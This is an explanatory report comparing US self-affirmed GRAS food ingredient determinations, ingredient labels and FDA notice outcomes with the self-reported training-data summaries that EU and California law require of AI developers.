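# Food additive self-certification and what it suggests about AI training data disclosure

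## What food self-certification and training data disclosure have in common

In both food self-certification and training data disclosure, a company rather than a regulator answers for what is in a product. In the United States, a food company may conclude on its own that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without telling the government. Companies have been able to do this for nearly seventy years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). The European Union has required AI developers to publish a summary of the data used to build their models since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. Developers write these summaries themselves, and few outsiders can check them. The AI rules are still new, whereas decades of practice have exposed the weak points of the food system.

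### Food additives, GRAS substances and labels

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most of the country's food supply. Its *Food Labeling Guide* (2013) describes the agency's task as making sure that food is "safe, wholesome and properly labeled".

Under US law, a food additive is a substance added to food that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, unless an exemption applies. One example is xanthan gum, which thickens salad dressing and chocolate milk. The FDA explains that a manufacturer seeking approval files a petition with evidence on how it makes the substance, how much of it people will eat and what the body does with it. The agency then decides whether there is "a reasonable certainty of no harm". If so, it issues a regulation, which may name the foods in which companies can use the additive and cap the amounts.

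Some substances are exempt from this procedure because they are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. The term covers uses of a substance that qualified experts generally accept as safe. The FDA's examples are canola oil, vinegar and black pepper. The FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* sets out two ways to qualify. A substance that people ate before 1958 can qualify through a long history of common use. A newer substance needs scientific evidence of the same quantity and quality as the FDA would demand for an additive.

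The safety standard for a new GRAS ingredient is no lower than for an additive, but the company applies it instead of the FDA. The FDA encourages companies to notify it of their conclusions, although the law does not require them to. A conclusion that a company reaches without notifying the FDA is called self-affirmed GRAS. On 10 August 2026, the agency proposed a new rule to tighten this system, according to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS) Notification Program*.

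A company that puts a new ingredient into a packaged food may have to produce a safety conclusion, an ingredient list and a nutrition panel. The safety conclusion can stay in the company's files, although the data that establish safety must be public. The ingredient list goes on the package. According to the FDA's *Types of Food Ingredients*, it runs from the heaviest ingredient to the lightest, and some ingredients can appear under collective names, such as "spices" or "flavors", instead of being named individually.

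The Nutrition Facts panel gives the amounts of calories, fat, salt and other nutrients in a serving. The FDA's *How to Understand and Use the Nutrition Facts Label* uses a frozen lasagna as an example. One cup has 280 calories and 850 milligrams of sodium, which is 37% of the recommended daily limit, and the FDA counts 20% or more as high. The ingredient list gives shoppers no such standard. If it includes xanthan gum, they learn that the gum is in the food but not whether that is good or bad. Companies write both the panel and the list, and the FDA does not approve labels before sale.

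### Training data, fine-tuning and the summary

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot gets most of its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by hand. For a language model, these examples are mostly text, often in enormous quantities from the web. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely next time. If thousands of recipes contain the phrase "bring a large pot of salted water", the model ends up giving "water" a high probability after "bring a large pot of salted".

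Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller set of data, to change what it does. An insurance company might fine-tune a general model on two thousand of its own letters to customers so that the model drafts replies in the company's format and tone. The insurer knows those letters well but may know almost nothing about the text used to train the original model, which another company built.

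Several groups want to know what data a model was trained on. Authors want to know whether a developer used their books, and people whose personal details are online have a similar interest. Training data also affect how well a model works and for whom. Researchers have traced facial recognition errors on some skin tones to photo collections that included too few people with those skin tones.

A training-data summary is a public document in which a developer describes the data used to train a model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides it into general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and a description of how the developer processed the data. The EU summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. AB 2013, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training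 Data Transparency* (2024), requires a "high-level summary" on the developer's own website and applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022. Neither law requires a developer to publish the data itself.

### Deciding that a product meets a standard, and describing it

In self-certification, a regulated company itself decides that it meets a standard. In self-affirmed GRAS, for example, the company concludes that its ingredient meets the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. In self-reported disclosure, a company must write and publish information about its product, without any finding that the product is safe. Ingredient lists and training data summaries are both self-reported disclosures.

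People often confuse disclosing ingredients with certifying safety, but the two fail in different ways. An ingredient list is wrong when it leaves out something that is in the food, and a laboratory can often detect the omission. A safety conclusion can be wrong even when every fact in the company's file is right, because the company misjudged what those facts add up to. To challenge it, an outsider needs the file and the expertise to dispute the reasoning. A harmful food can have an accurate ingredient list, just as a complete training-data summary can describe unlawfully collected data. The European Commission states that a provider remains responsible under copyright and data protection law for how it gathered the data, whatever its summary contains.

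The comparison between food and AI therefore involves two food regimes. The ingredient label corresponds to the training-data summary. Both describe what went into a product, the company writes both, and no regulator approves either in advance. Both also allow general terms. A sauce maker can write "spices", and the European template lets a developer describe many privately obtained datasets without naming them. Both are also meant to help people compare products. The FDA advises shoppers to compare foods by their labels. Jacqui Irwin, the legislator behind AB 2013, argued that consumers could use the summaries to compare competing AI systems, according to *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill before it passed.

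GRAS corresponds to a less visible decision, a developer's own judgement that a rule does not apply to it or that it has met the rule. For example, AB 2013 exempts a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. A company that sells a fraud detector has to decide whether its product qualifies. If it decides that it does, it publishes nothing and need not report the decision to anyone. An outsider who finds no summary on the company's website cannot tell whether the company read the exemption correctly, interpreted it to suit itself, or neglected the requirement. The FDA is in much the same position with self-affirmed GRAS, since an ingredient without a notice may be safe or may never have been properly assessed.

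This second parallel is looser than the one with the ingredient label. A GRAS conclusion is a judgement about harm, whereas the fraud detector's maker has judged only the scope of a disclosure law. Still, in both cases a company's own reading of a statute exempts it from a public duty.

A training-data summary is like an ingredient list because it describes inputs, although the writers who brought food labels into the AI debate mostly used the nutrition panel as their example. The AI rules have no close counterpart to that panel, which describes the finished food. The nearest equivalent would be test results for the finished model.

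### Where the nutrition-label comparison came from

The comparison with food labels predates the laws and was first made to help engineers. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard label for datasets, modelled on Nutrition Facts, including its black type on a white background. In a small online survey reported in the paper, 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for examining data before building a model. The sample skewed heavily towards private-sector workers in America and Europe, so the figure is rough.

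"The Dataset Nutrition Label" presents a prototype label, in seven parts, for a database of payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals. The simplest part lists basic facts such as the file's size and licence. The most ambitious compares the payments with census figures and shows a slight correlation between payments and the share of white residents in a zip code, which a specialist would want to know before training a model on the data.

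The labels were meant for data specialists choosing a dataset, not for members of the public. Holland and colleagues left open who would write them. The proposal already faced the difficulty of self-reporting, because they thought the owner of confidential data would probably have to write its label. They suggested that a label might state who made it and how that person was connected to the data.

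*The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the label around the intended use of the data, because practitioners had told the team that one fixed label could not serve everybody. A dataset might be "healthy" for one use and not for another. GRAS status similarly applies to a particular use of a substance, not to the substance in general. The team built its new prototypes from open datasets, since an outside label-maker has to be able to see the data. It also worried that someone might misuse a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults.

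*The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) extends the food comparison by describing the whole process of making AI as baking, with data as the ingredients. It notes that the designers of AI systems often cannot see how the datasets they use came about. The producer of an AI system, like the buyer, may therefore not know the full recipe.

The early labels were voluntary, and outsiders with access to the data could make them. Lawmakers turned them into compulsory summaries that developers write about data which, for the most part, nobody else can inspect. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford University, gives academic advocates of "nutrition facts for AI" part of the credit for the new laws. It then uses the same comparison against those advocates, arguing that weak enforcement undermines American food labels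 and threatens to do the same to data disclosure.

### Four questions for any such regime

The same four questions show how much a company's statement is worth, whether the company is certifying something or only describing it: who decides, who is told, who can check, and what happens if the statement is wrong. A regime can do well on one question and badly on another.

A company that stands to profit from an answer is rarely the best judge of it, so it matters who decides. Even a plain description involves decisions, such as which collective name to use or how finely to divide a list of sources.

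Companies can disclose information to a regulator or to the public. An ingredient list reaches shoppers directly, while a GRAS notice goes to the FDA, which puts it in a public inventory that few shoppers will ever open.

Whether outsiders can check a company's claims depends largely on whether they can get hold of the material those claims describe. Anyone can buy a jar of sauce and send it to a laboratory, but using a chatbot does not give people access to its training data, and the developer usually holds the only complete copy.

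The consequences if the statement is wrong depend on enforcement as much as on the law itself. Shen and colleagues report that between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading food labels.

The table gives the answers in outline for the three statements that matter most to the comparison.

| | Self-affirmed GRAS conclusion | Ingredient list | Training-data summary |
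|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company judges the use safe | The company writes the list, under naming rules | The developer writes the summary, from a template (EU) or a list of topics (California) |
| Who is told | Nobody outside the company, unless it chooses to tell them | Anyone who picks up the package | Anyone who visits the developer's website |
| Who can check | The FDA, if it learns of the use | The FDA, and anyone who can pay for a test, for many ingredients | In the EU, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, though it does not check individual works; AB 2013 names no agency |
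| What happens if it is wrong | The FDA can warn the company, alert the public or act to stop sales | The FDA can go to court; competitors can sue | EU fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; in California, probably up to $2,500 per violation under a general law on unfair competition |

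## How a company declares its own ingredient safe

### An exemption written with table salt in mind

A company's right to declare its own ingredient safe comes from an exception in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, which otherwise required companies to show the FDA that a substance was safe before putting it in food. Congress passed the law, with the food industry's support, because the public was worried about the growing use of chemicals in food. The FDA gives this history in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), its final rule on the GRAS exemption.

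Congress defined "food additive" to include almost any substance that becomes part of a food or affects its characteristics. It excluded every use that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, based on either common use before 1958 or "scientific procedures".

Legislators had salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar in mind for the exemption, according to the law article *Whose Burden Is It Anyway*. *FDA's Approach to the GRAS Provision* (Gaynor, Bonnette and colleagues, 2006) quotes the hearings, where FDA commissioner George Larrick told Congress that the exemption would spare companies from doing studies on table salt but would not let them go on using synthetic emulsifiers without proof of safety. Martin Dies, a Texas congressman, found the wording too vague. He asked, "If you go into the courthouse, who is an expert?" and how many experts would have to agree. Larrick replied that the FDA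 had used the same language since 1938 and had handled more than 10,000 applications for new drugs. That figure counted only drugs that companies had submitted, so it did not show how the language worked for products they had judged safe on their own.

The wording also covered much more than Larrick's example. An ingredient invented after 1958 can qualify through scientific procedures, and Congress did not say who decides whether the experts agree.

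The FDA published its first list of GRAS substances in December 1958 and acknowledged that listing them all was impractical. Companies with unlisted substances often wrote to the agency for its opinion. The replies were informal, the FDA did not consider itself bound by them, and often only the company that had asked could see them. The FDA revoked these letters in 1970.

In October 1969 the FDA removed cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, from its GRAS list after research linked them to bladder tumours in rats. The agency admits in *History of the GRAS List and SCOGS Reviews* that it had not tried to evaluate the science on the listed substances systematically until then. President Nixon ordered a review the same month. The FDA gave much of the work to an outside committee of scientists, who had produced 151 reports on more than 400 substances by 1982. The reports did not cover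 many of the ingredients that companies were selling based on their own safety conclusions.

For those ingredients, the FDA created a voluntary petition process in 1972. A company could ask the agency to affirm that a use was GRAS, and the FDA would invite public comments and, if satisfied, issue a regulation. Canola oil went through this process. Gaynor and colleagues report that petitions completed after August 1990 generally took more than six years. In 1997 the FDA proposed replacing the petition with a notice, which it would answer by letter without ruling on the ingredient's status. The FDA took an average of 162 days to answer the notices it completed by the end of 2005.

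The FDA ran the notice system as a pilot for nineteen years. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged it to finish the rule and to collect basic information about every GRAS conclusion. The final rule came in August 2016, after a consent decree in a lawsuit by the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Rule Formalizes Voluntary GRAS Notification System for Substances Added to Food* (2016). Covington, another law firm, told clients in *FDA Issues a Final Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) that the rule "mostly codifies the status quo". Some members of the public had asked the FDA to make notices compulsory or to set up a public register of GRAS substances. The agency refused both because it considered the statute "silent" about companies reporting GRAS uses. Its August 2026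 proposal departs from that position.

### The legal standard

In principle, GRAS status is harder to earn than FDA approval. Both require a reasonable certainty of no harm, and scientists judging this must consider how much people will probably consume, what related substances are already in the diet, and the margin of safety. For GRAS status, it must also be common knowledge among experts in the field that the use is safe. The FDA describes cases in which it found enough evidence that a use was safe but not that it was GRAS, and it approved those uses as food additives.

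An ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) only if experts can obtain the evidence for its safety and accept it. Evidence usually becomes available through publication in a peer-reviewed journal. A company may add unpublished studies as corroboration, but experts must be able to reach the same conclusion without them. If the company needs a trade secret to prove that its ingredient is safe, the ingredient is not GRAS. A published 90-day toxicology study can support a GRAS conclusion, but a published remark that an unpublished study found no adverse effects does not make that study available.

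Acceptance is harder to define. The FDA rejects the opinions of scientists without the relevant expertise, and it asks whether the members of an expert panel represent the wider field. It has never set the number of experts who must agree, so Dies's question from 1958 is still unanswered.

### From intended use to sale

The FDA prescribes no procedure for a company that does not share its conclusion with the agency, but the main steps follow from the standard. A hypothetical company that wants to add a plant extract to a snack bar can serve as an example.

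The snack company first has to define how it will use the extract, since its safety conclusion will cover only that use. For example, the FDA's list covers caffeine in cola-type drinks at up to 0.02%, but that listing did not cover the later use of caffeine in alcoholic drinks. The company settles which foods will contain the extract, how much each will contain and what the extract is for. It also specifies how it makes the extract, since a change of solvent can change the impurities.

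Next it estimates how much people will eat. Suppose each bar contains 200 milligrams and a keen customer eats two a day. That makes 400 milligrams, and other foods naturally supply another 100, for a total of 500. Suppose a published study found that rats were unharmed by a daily dose of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists usually divide this dose by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and from one person to another. The result is 10 milligrams per kilogram, or 700 milligrams a day for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms. The bar passes because the estimated 500 milligrams is below that limit.

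The extract passes on the assumption that nobody else is adding it to food. If a drinks company has privately reached its own GRAS conclusion and sells a bottle containing 300 milligrams, a customer who buys both products consumes 800 milligrams a day. Each company has done its arithmetic correctly, and neither need know about the other. A commenter on the 2016 rule objected that without compulsory notices, nobody can assess the combined effect of similar substances. The FDA concedes that it can find intake hard to assess when companies introduce new uses without consulting it, as they have with caffeine in energy drinks.

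The company then looks for public studies of toxicity, DNA damage, reproductive effects and cancer, and for research on how the body absorbs and excretes the substance, according to IFIC's *How Food Ingredients Get The Green Light*, a guide from an industry-backed group. If the company sends the FDA a notice, it must certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the notice is complete and balanced and includes the unfavourable findings. If it sends no notice, the same scientific criteria apply, but it doesn't have to sign this certification.

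Companies usually convene a panel of experts, but they don't have to. A company may hire a single consultant to sign off on an ingredient's safety, according to MPR News' *How the food industry relies on scientists with Big Tobacco ties* (2015). Mwangi (2026), a consultant who has worked for Nestlé and Coca-Cola, defends self-certification in *The Future of Self-Affirmed GRAS* and writes that a good panel can cost more than $500,000.

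Finally, the company writes up its reasoning and starts selling the ingredient. If it notifies the FDA, its notice must have seven parts, from the identity of the substance to a list of the supporting data, and must identify which of those data are public. If it self-affirms instead, it can write up its reasoning in any form, because the law requires only the evidence to be public.

Even the first half of that rule may be weaker in practice than it looks. Mwangi, an experienced practitioner, writes that the science must already be in the public domain, but also that the "supporting data may never become public". The FDA's rule lets companies keep data secret only if the safety conclusion does not depend on it. Given Mwangi's description, some companies may well be withholding data that their conclusions do depend on, and the FDA cannot check for this in files it has not seen.

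Outsiders who know that the extract is on sale can check the published studies, but not the intake estimate, the company's reasons for trusting one study over another, or its grounds for believing that experts agree. The FDA can ask to see a file, but it has rarely done so. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, found that the agency only once sought a GRAS conclusion that nobody had sent it between 1997 and 2012. That was in 2010, when it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had judged the caffeine GRAS, and none had.

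### Who makes the safety decision

In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of 451 notices, Neltner and colleagues also examined the people who made the safety decisions that companies did send in. One author classified each notice by who had made the decision, and a contractor checked a random 15%. The team assessed conflicts of interest with a test from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. The test is based on how likely a financial interest is to unduly influence a judgement and how serious the harm would be.

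In every case, the manufacturer or its consultant employed or chose whoever made the decision. In *Out of balance*, Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) repeated the analysis on 403 later notices and found much the same, except that manufacturers' own staff made a larger share of the decisions.

| Who made the safety decision | 1997–2012, Neltner and colleagues | 2015–2020, Matouskova and colleagues |
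|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant | 64.3% | 57% |
| Employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% | 30% |
| Employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer hired | 13.3% | 13% |

The panels were small and repeatedly drew on the same people. In the earlier period they averaged 3.5 members, and one person sat on 128 of the 290 panels. Ten people held 43% of the seats, and more than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of them. In the later period, seven people held 46% of the seats.

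James Heimbach, who has convened such panels for decades, defended the practice to MPR News, saying companies return to the same experts because they have "sterling reputations" and know the work. In *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, an industry critic of the 2013 study told NutraIngredients-USA that Neltner and colleagues should be pleased to see a former editor of a leading toxicology journal on so many panels. Neltner and colleagues accept that experienced panellists may know the criteria better, but they doubt that experts are so scarce, since a professional institute had certified 1,200 food scientists.

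The study has limits, most of which its authors state. They could examine only notices, so they learned nothing about conclusions that companies kept to themselves. They left out the flavour industry's panel. They could see who employed a panellist but not the panellist's other income. They did not test whether any decision was wrong, and they say that a conflict of interest does not prove bias. A panel that rejected an ingredient would probably have left no notice to count, so even strict panels would be expected to show a high rate of agreement in the notices. Three of the six authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which was running a project critical of food additive oversight, and two of them also worked on the later study.

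The figures do show how the companies arranged the decision. The law requires general agreement among experts, but the usual evidence is the agreement of three or four people chosen by the seller, or of one of its employees. The FDA had no questions about roughly 81% of the notices it evaluated up to 2015, so it seldom objected formally, but those were cases that companies had been willing to submit.

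To improve the panels, the FDA drafted nonbinding guidance in 2017 and completed it in 2022. It recommends that companies disclose financial conflicts, avoid former employees of the manufacturer and choose a fresh panel for each substance. None of the panels that Matouskova and colleagues examined from 2018 to 2020 followed these recommendations. One consulting firm's managing partner regularly sat on panels that the firm had convened, which the FDA specifically discourages. The guidance also covers only panels, so a company can avoid it by leaving the decision to an employee.

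### The flavour industry's panel

The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association (FEMA), a trade body, sponsors a standing panel of experts that decides whether flavouring substances are GRAS, and food companies generally accept its decisions. Neltner and colleagues report that these decisions appear in a trade magazine, *Food Technology*, without the reasoning or the safety data. They add that the panel also writes to the FDA, but the public cannot read the letters and the agency does not review the decisions.

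In 2026 the FDA calculated how many substances depend on this panel, as part of the economic analysis for its proposed rule, also called *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*. The FDA's inventory lists 2,714 substances that the panel has evaluated, and FEMA's publications add 302, for a total of 3,016. FDA regulations authorise 1,256 of these as flavours and prohibit 20. The remaining 1,740 are on the market under the GRAS exemption, based on the panel's conclusions. That is nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 substances that the FDA assumes companies have self-affirmed in all other categories combined.

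Being among the 1,740 does not make a flavour dangerous. Companies use flavourings in small amounts, and too much of one tends to spoil the food. The company whose substance is under review also does not choose the panel's members. For that reason, Neltner and colleagues consider a standing panel less prone to conflicts of interest than one the manufacturer picks, provided that whoever selects it is not close to the manufacturers. But FEMA is an association of manufacturers. The FDA advises against standing panels because their members come to think alike over time. A single panel also covers so many substances that any mistake in its methods could affect a large share of them.

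### The case for self-affirmation

The legal defence of self-certification is that an ingredient can be generally recognized as safe (GRAS) even if the FDA has never heard of it. In *Governmentally Recognized as Safe*, the food and drug lawyers Carvajal, Ellison and Hyman (2025) call GRAS status "a state of being". It depends on expert opinion or a history of use, so the FDA does not confer it. A federal court accepted much of this in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*, when it upheld the 2016 rule. The plaintiffs had argued that the FDA cannot weigh the combined effect of similar substances, as the statute requires, unless it knows what is already in food. The court thought it "dubious" that Congress would have imposed a duty to notify so indirectly.

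This is a strong reading of the statute, but if GRAS status is a fact about what experts think, a company can be wrong about it. Its ingredient is then an unapproved additive from the first day of sale. The reading also doesn't imply that companies should be free to keep their conclusions secret, since the court decided only that Congress had not clearly required them to report. Broad Leib (2024), a critic of the system, says the ruling "codified" the gaps in the FDA's oversight.

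Defenders also say that approving every ingredient in advance would overwhelm the FDA, and its history supports them. The review that Nixon ordered took a decade to cover some 400 substances, and the petitions of the 1990s took more than six years each. Carvajal and colleagues add that the FDA's food programme has been losing staff. Even notices could overwhelm the agency if every company sent one at once. It filed 614 notices for human food between 1998 and the end of 2015, about 34 a year, and at that pace it would need nearly sixty years to get through 2,000 more.

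But the critics mostly ask for less than approval. The GAO wanted basic information from each company, and Neltner and colleagues wanted notice of each conclusion and of the financial interests of the people who reached it. The FDA could then review only the cases that looked risky. Petitions were slow because each one ended in a formal regulation, which a register of names, uses and doses would not have needed.

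Mwangi's own argument for self-affirmation is that it is faster. Around 2001, beverage companies were racing to be first with the sweetener stevia, and they relied on published safety studies to reach the market ahead of their rivals. The essential evidence has to be public anyway, but a notice would also reveal a company's plan, because its contents are open to public disclosure from the day the FDA receives it. Companies therefore have a real commercial interest in silence, but only in the timing of disclosure, which a short delay before publication could protect while still keeping the FDA informed.

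The last defence is that the seller faces consequences if it is wrong about safety. The FDA can act to stop sales of an unlawful additive and of foods that contain it, and it reminds companies in its no-questions letters that they remain responsible for safety. The threat can work, as it did when the four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks stopped distributing them after the FDA sent warning letters in 2010. But those drinks were conspicuous and caused harm quickly. The agency acknowledges in its 2026 analysis that it may learn of an unsafe self-affirmed ingredient "only after a public health concern emerges".

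Liability deters much less when harm builds up slowly. Food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, then the main source of artificial trans fat, for many years based on their own conclusion that the oils were GRAS. In 2015 the FDA determined that experts no longer agreed the oils were safe. According to Mwangi, removing them prevents thousands of heart attacks and deaths a year, but a patient could hardly have traced a heart attack to one manufacturer's crackers.

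## What the regulator saw, and how unsafe ingredients were found

### What a notice contains and how the FDA replies

When the FDA learns of a new safety conclusion, it is usually from a GRAS notice. In *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al*, the federal judge Broderick (2021) describes the notice's seven parts. The company must provide a signed certification, an intake estimate and a list of supporting data. It must also describe how it makes the substance, any natural limit on use (such as the level at which the food becomes unpalatable), any history of use before 1958 on which it relies, and why it considers the use GRAS.

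Many companies meet with the FDA before submitting a notice. FDA scientists discuss the evidence informally at these meetings, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), and a company may drop its plan if the scientists expect the evidence to be insufficient. Ingredients abandoned at this stage never appear in the published figures. If the company goes ahead, a team of reviewers evaluates the notice, asks questions and accepts extra material. The FDA has 180 days to answer and can extend that by 90.

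The agency can reply to a company's notice in three ways. A no-questions letter means the agency has no questions at present about the company's conclusion. An insufficient-basis letter means the notice does not support the conclusion, because data are missing or because the data raise doubts about safety. A cease-to-evaluate letter confirms the company has withdrawn its notice.

The FDA posts all these letters online. An insufficient-basis letter includes the agency's reasons, so a bakery thinking of buying the ingredient can read what worried the reviewers, but a cease-to-evaluate letter leaves those concerns out.

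### Why a company can withdraw and still sell

A company may withdraw its notice at any time before the FDA replies and go on selling the ingredient. The notice never gave it permission to sell, so it relies on its own conclusion, as it did before writing to the agency. GAO points out that even an insufficient-basis letter doesn't stop sales by itself. To stop them, the FDA has to begin a separate enforcement case.

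*Generally Recognized as Secret* (Neltner and Maffini, 2014), a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, includes an FDA officer's notes of telephone calls with one company. The company asked whether it could withdraw instead of receiving an adverse letter, and the officer said it could. The company later asked whether it could still sell the product after withdrawing, and the officer wrote, "I said yes."

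Withdrawal often suits the agency too. Neltner and Maffini found that the FDA often warned a company that it would reject a notice unless the company withdrew it. A refusal would have been public and would have discouraged food manufacturers from buying the ingredient.

They based this finding on the FDA's correspondence about 20 notices, 16 of them withdrawn, which they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One notice concerned theobromine, a stimulant found in cocoa, which a US firm wanted to add to bread, cereal, drinks and other foods. The firm's estimate of how much people would eat was more than five times the safe level its own consultant had reported. The firm also had no convincing explanation for testicular damage in rats and rabbits. The FDA was especially worried about baby food. The firm withdrew the notice, but Neltner and Maffini found theobromine among the ingredients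 of more than 20 products, though apparently not in baby food.

Another set of withdrawn notices covered protein, fibre and flour from sweet lupin, a legume that can cause reactions in people with peanut allergies. The FDA thought that even a warning label would not protect them. Neltner and Maffini found lupin in more than 20 products, none of which seemed to carry a warning.

These cases do not show that the companies ignored the FDA. Neltner and Maffini could not tell who had supplied the theobromine, and they found no evidence that the Australian lupin firm was selling in the United States. A Japanese company that had twice withdrawn a notice for EGCG, a compound in green tea, told them it was not selling in the United States either, but two other companies apparently were. A withdrawal does not stop other companies from selling the ingredient, and those companies may never learn what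 the FDA's reviewers objected to, because the agency publishes no explanation.

The sample is also weak evidence about withdrawals in general, since Neltner and Maffini picked chemicals that they already knew were in food. Many of the other withdrawals seem to have a more innocent explanation. By Neltner and Maffini's own count, 54 companies withdrew weak notices and later sent revised ones that passed the FDA's review.

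### The outcomes to March 2025

Companies had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025, the first of them in 1998, according to the FDA's economic analysis of its 2026 proposal. The agency was still evaluating 94 and had finished with the other 1,215, as follows.

| Outcome | Notices | Share of the 1,215 | Human food only (1,144) | Animal food only (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-questions letter | 961 | 79.1% | 80.8% | 52.1% |
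| Withdrawn | 231 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 39.4% |
| Insufficient basis | 23 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 8.5% |

The FDA refused about one notice in 53, and companies withdrew ten for every one it refused. Excluding withdrawals, the agency had no questions about 97.7% of the notices it ruled on.

The low refusal rate doesn't by itself show that the ingredients were safe, because companies can withdraw notices before the FDA rules on them. The human food figures from different years suggest that such withdrawals have helped keep refusals low. According to GAO, the FDA had refused 16 of the notices it received up to the end of 2008. Neltner and Maffini counted 17 refusals by February 2014, and the FDA's total in March 2025 was still 17. In those last eleven years, the agency finished with 678 more notices for human food and refused none, while companies withdrew another 123.

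It is also unfair to count every withdrawal as a hidden refusal, because some companies withdraw for commercial reasons and others withdraw and then resubmit. Neltner and Maffini came close to doing this when they added withdrawals to rejections and concluded that the FDA had found flaws in one notice in five. The FDA gives each resubmission a new number, so one ingredient can count once as withdrawn and once as a success. In the first eleven years, companies withdrew 41 notices, and GAO found 16 such resubmissions. The true rate of serious problems is between 2% and 21% of finished notices, and the published letters are not enough to narrow that range.

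The rate, whatever it is, leaves out the ingredients that companies never showed the FDA. A company with a weak file has the most reason not to send it, but a company may also skip the notice simply to save money. The outcomes therefore don't show whether the unseen ingredients are worse.

A no-questions letter is also based on the evidence available when the FDA issued it. Up to 2010 the FDA had never retracted one, according to GAO, but it had not systematically reviewed its old decisions either.

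### Estimates of the ingredients nobody reported

The FDA does not know how many self-affirmed ingredients are in food. In its analysis, it assumes there are between 1,000 and 3,000 and uses the midpoint, 2,000, to calculate costs.

The lower figure comes from *Navigating the U.S. Food Additive Regulatory Program* (2011), by Neltner and other researchers, who interviewed people in the food industry and reviewed public notices and reports. The FDA offers no evidence for the upper figure. The 2011 estimate covered human food, including substances in packaging, whereas the FDA's range covers both human and animal food. The agency has asked for public comment on these assumptions.

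The figure of 1,000 appears in both the NRDC report and campaign material, which can make it look better supported than it is. Both trace back to a single fifteen-year-old estimate, whose lead author is among the system's best-known critics. The figure may still be roughly right, or it may be far too low, given how many new ingredients companies have introduced since.

If the range is accurate, the 1,309 notices cover 57% of the total at the low end, 40% at the midpoint and 30% at the high end. The real shares would be lower because the notices include repeats and withdrawals.

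In 2010, one international food company told GAO's auditors that it made about five GRAS determinations a year without notifying the FDA, usually for new uses of substances already considered GRAS for something else. At that rate it would have made about 55 from 1998 through 2008, a period in which all companies together sent the FDA 274 notices.

Neltner and Maffini tried to identify the unreported ingredients. They started with 398 chemicals from 163 companies, which they found through a consulting firm's online database, tips from consultants who attended trade shows, and the FDA's list of withdrawn and rejected notices. They removed chemicals that were apparently not sold for use in US food or that the FDA had reviewed, then asked the remaining companies for their safety determinations. Three companies provided them. Neltner and Maffini classified the determinations for the remaining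 275 chemicals, from 56 companies, as undisclosed.

The total of 275 chemicals is uncertain because 186 of them come from two Chinese suppliers that never answered, and not answering an advocacy group's email does not prove that a company is selling an ingredient on a secret conclusion. Without those two, the count falls to 89 chemicals from 54 companies. FDA Law Blog's *Setting the Record Straight on GRAS* attacked the report within days as one of several flawed criticisms of the system. The best-supported finding is that few companies would show their reasoning. Of the 35 that replied without providing a determination, 13 offered only assurances that their products were safe, four wanted a confidentiality agreement, seven pointed to a published study and 11 did not follow through.

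About 20 companies explained why they had not gone to the FDA. Most often, they feared that competitors would copy a formula or manufacturing process from the posted notice. Several did not want to wait for an answer, although they could have sold the ingredient in the meantime. Others wanted to test the market cheaply first. Some misunderstood the law, thinking that an employee's opinion was enough or that a study showing an ingredient worked also showed it was safe.

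Some makers of dietary supplements had another reason to declare ingredients GRAS. They must normally notify the FDA before selling a new supplement ingredient, but not if its use in food is GRAS. Because GRAS notices are voluntary, they can declare the food use GRAS and sell the supplement without notifying the FDA at all.

GAO reports that food manufacturers may prefer or insist on ingredients that have a no-questions letter, which gives suppliers a reason to notify the FDA. Companies filed about 25 notices a year between 1998 and 2008. By 2024 the average was 75, a figure the FDA gave McDonagh (2024) for *Unsafe Ingredients May Enter US Foods Via FDA 'Loophole,' Scientists Warn*. Without a count of self-affirmed ingredients, nobody can say whether this growth means the FDA now sees a larger share of the total.

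### The 2010 audit

GAO concluded that the FDA's oversight did not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS determinations, because the agency reviewed only those that companies chose to send. The FDA announced in 1997 that it would randomly audit companies' safety files, but by 2010 it had not audited any. To audit the companies that never sent notices, it would first have had to identify them.

FDA officials were less troubled, telling GAO that the law made companies responsible for these determinations, that the agency would act against any company that got one wrong, and that GRAS substances generally posed a low risk. GAO replied that the FDA would struggle to trace a health problem to an ingredient it did not know about. A packaged food may have dozens of ingredients, and reports of bad reactions seldom identify which one was responsible.

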